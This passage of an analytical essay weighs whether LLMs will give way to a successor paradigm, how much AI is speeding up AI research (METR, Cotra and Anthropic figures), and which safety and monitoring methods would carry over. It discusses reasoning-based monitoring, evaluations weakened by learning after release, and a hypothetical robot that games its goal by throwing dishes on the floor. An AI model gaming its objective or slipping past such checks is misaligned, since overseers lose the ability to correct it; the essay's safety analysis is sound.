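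A long delay could still end in a jump. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A quiet decade would therefore fit his prediction about as well as a prediction of slow progress throughout.

One suggested test of the case for delay is whether LLMs have automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032. Until then, they should benefit from rapid growth in computing power and a supply of fresh text. After that, further growth in computing power may have to wait for new chip factories, and the easily available text may have run out. If LLMs have not automated AI research by then, that would be strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm, but weaker evidence about how long it would take to find one.

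Some dangers would continue to grow during a delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task should fall at least fourfold a year from better chips and algorithms, even without further breakthroughs at the frontier. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If LLMs stalled tomorrow, far more people would still gain access to the most expensive things LLMs can do now.

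Hardware would also improve during a delay. If the computing power chips deliver per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 58 times as high after ten years, so a successor that arrived then could start on a much larger scale for the same money. But if disappointed investors had stopped funding data centres, there might be less hardware available overall.

The extra time would be valuable if people used it to prepare. Byrnes points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement, so even if AGI were 25 years away, that would not be a reason to ignore it.

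### AI's part in finding a successor

The search for a successor could be much shorter if AI does part of it. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research is METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI. If so, the pace without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times the old one.

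METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

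The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. AI research mainly speeds up the algorithmic part of effective compute. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 11.25-fold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, or growth of about 127-fold (11.25 × 11.25). If computing power still grows 3.75-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 34-fold. At the old rate, that much algorithmic improvement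 would take 3.2 years.

Cotra's own figure for this step is about 2.5–3, which she widens to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the speed of discovery grows with the square root of each. Without more computing power, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, so she raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

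Those reports deserve caution, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Other evidence points to a smaller but still large effect. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

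Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met if progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. The company has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

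By Cotra's formula, ten times as much research labour would make discoveries about 3.2 times faster, so a search that would have taken 15 years would take less than five. This assumes AI is as helpful in finding a new paradigm as in improving the present one, which is doubtful. METR measured progress on tasks that mostly have clear answers, but there may be no good score to guide the search for a new principle of learning. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall self-improvement.

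Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more than useful tools in the search for a successor, like programming software or Google. Recent proofs by LLMs suggest that they can contribute more, but proofs are unusually easy to check. If LLMs did fully automate AI research, the start of the danger would depend less on a successor, because a dangerous acceleration would begin while LLMs were still the main approach.

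Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. A two-week project takes about 80 hours of work. A time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 80 hours in a little under six months, at which point models would complete half of such projects.

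### Which safety methods would carry over

A faster search would leave less time to adapt safety methods to the new system, and some methods depend on features that only LLMs have.

| Method | What it depends on | Would it work on a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's reasoning | The system reasons in text | Only if the successor does too |
| Testing a model before release | The system stays the same after the test | Less well if it keeps learning |
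| Limiting perplexity | The system predicts text | Only if the successor does too |
| Limiting computing power for training | Dangerous systems need large data centres | Not if Byrnes is right |
| Restricting and recording an agent's actions | The system acts through equipment that people control | Mostly |
| Screening DNA orders and repairing software | Attackers need certain materials or security flaws | Yes, though stronger systems may find ways around them |

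The risk depends heavily on what replaces the transformer. If a state-space model did, developers could still train it to write out its reasoning and refuse dangerous requests. A JEPA planner compares lists of numbers rather than writing out its reasoning, so a safety team would have to find out what those numbers represent before it could read the system's plans.

Instructions could become less reliable too. LLMs learn from human text and usually interpret requests with some common sense, but Byrnes still expects a future system to follow its goals too literally. Suppose a robot's only goal is to make the scene match a picture of a tidy table. It could score well by throwing the dishes onto the floor, if the floor is outside the picture and the designers haven't added a penalty for breakages.

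Learning during use creates a problem for capability thresholds. A system might fail a test on biological weapons in March and work out the answer in June, without anyone releasing a new model. Continuous testing would help, but companies would have to test every copy that had learned something different.

Byrnes also doubts that the new systems could help solve their own safety problems. He thinks that by the time they could do useful safety research, building a superintelligence would be easier than making one safe. He wants researchers to prepare tests and secure environments before the method looks important, and to study the brain for clues about how such a system would behave. If the change were more gradual, as predicted in the reply to his essay, researchers could learn from weaker versions and adjust their methods.

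A successor might also be easier to control than an LLM. LeCun's planners score possible actions against a stated objective, which engineers can inspect and change, while an LLM's goals are spread across its parameters. This would help only if the objective covered everything people cared about and the system predicted consequences correctly.

Differences in safety can change what the opening example implies about risk. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes from LLMs, and a 30% chance if it comes from a successor that existing safety methods do not fit. The risk over five years is then

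0.25 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.0625,

or 6.25%, with more than half of it coming from the less likely route. If researchers then proved that LLMs could never reach AGI, the chance of AGI within five years would fall from 37.5% to 25%, but the chance of catastrophe would rise to 7.5%. With these probabilities of AGI, the proof would be good news for safety only if a successor were less than twice as dangerous as an LLM.
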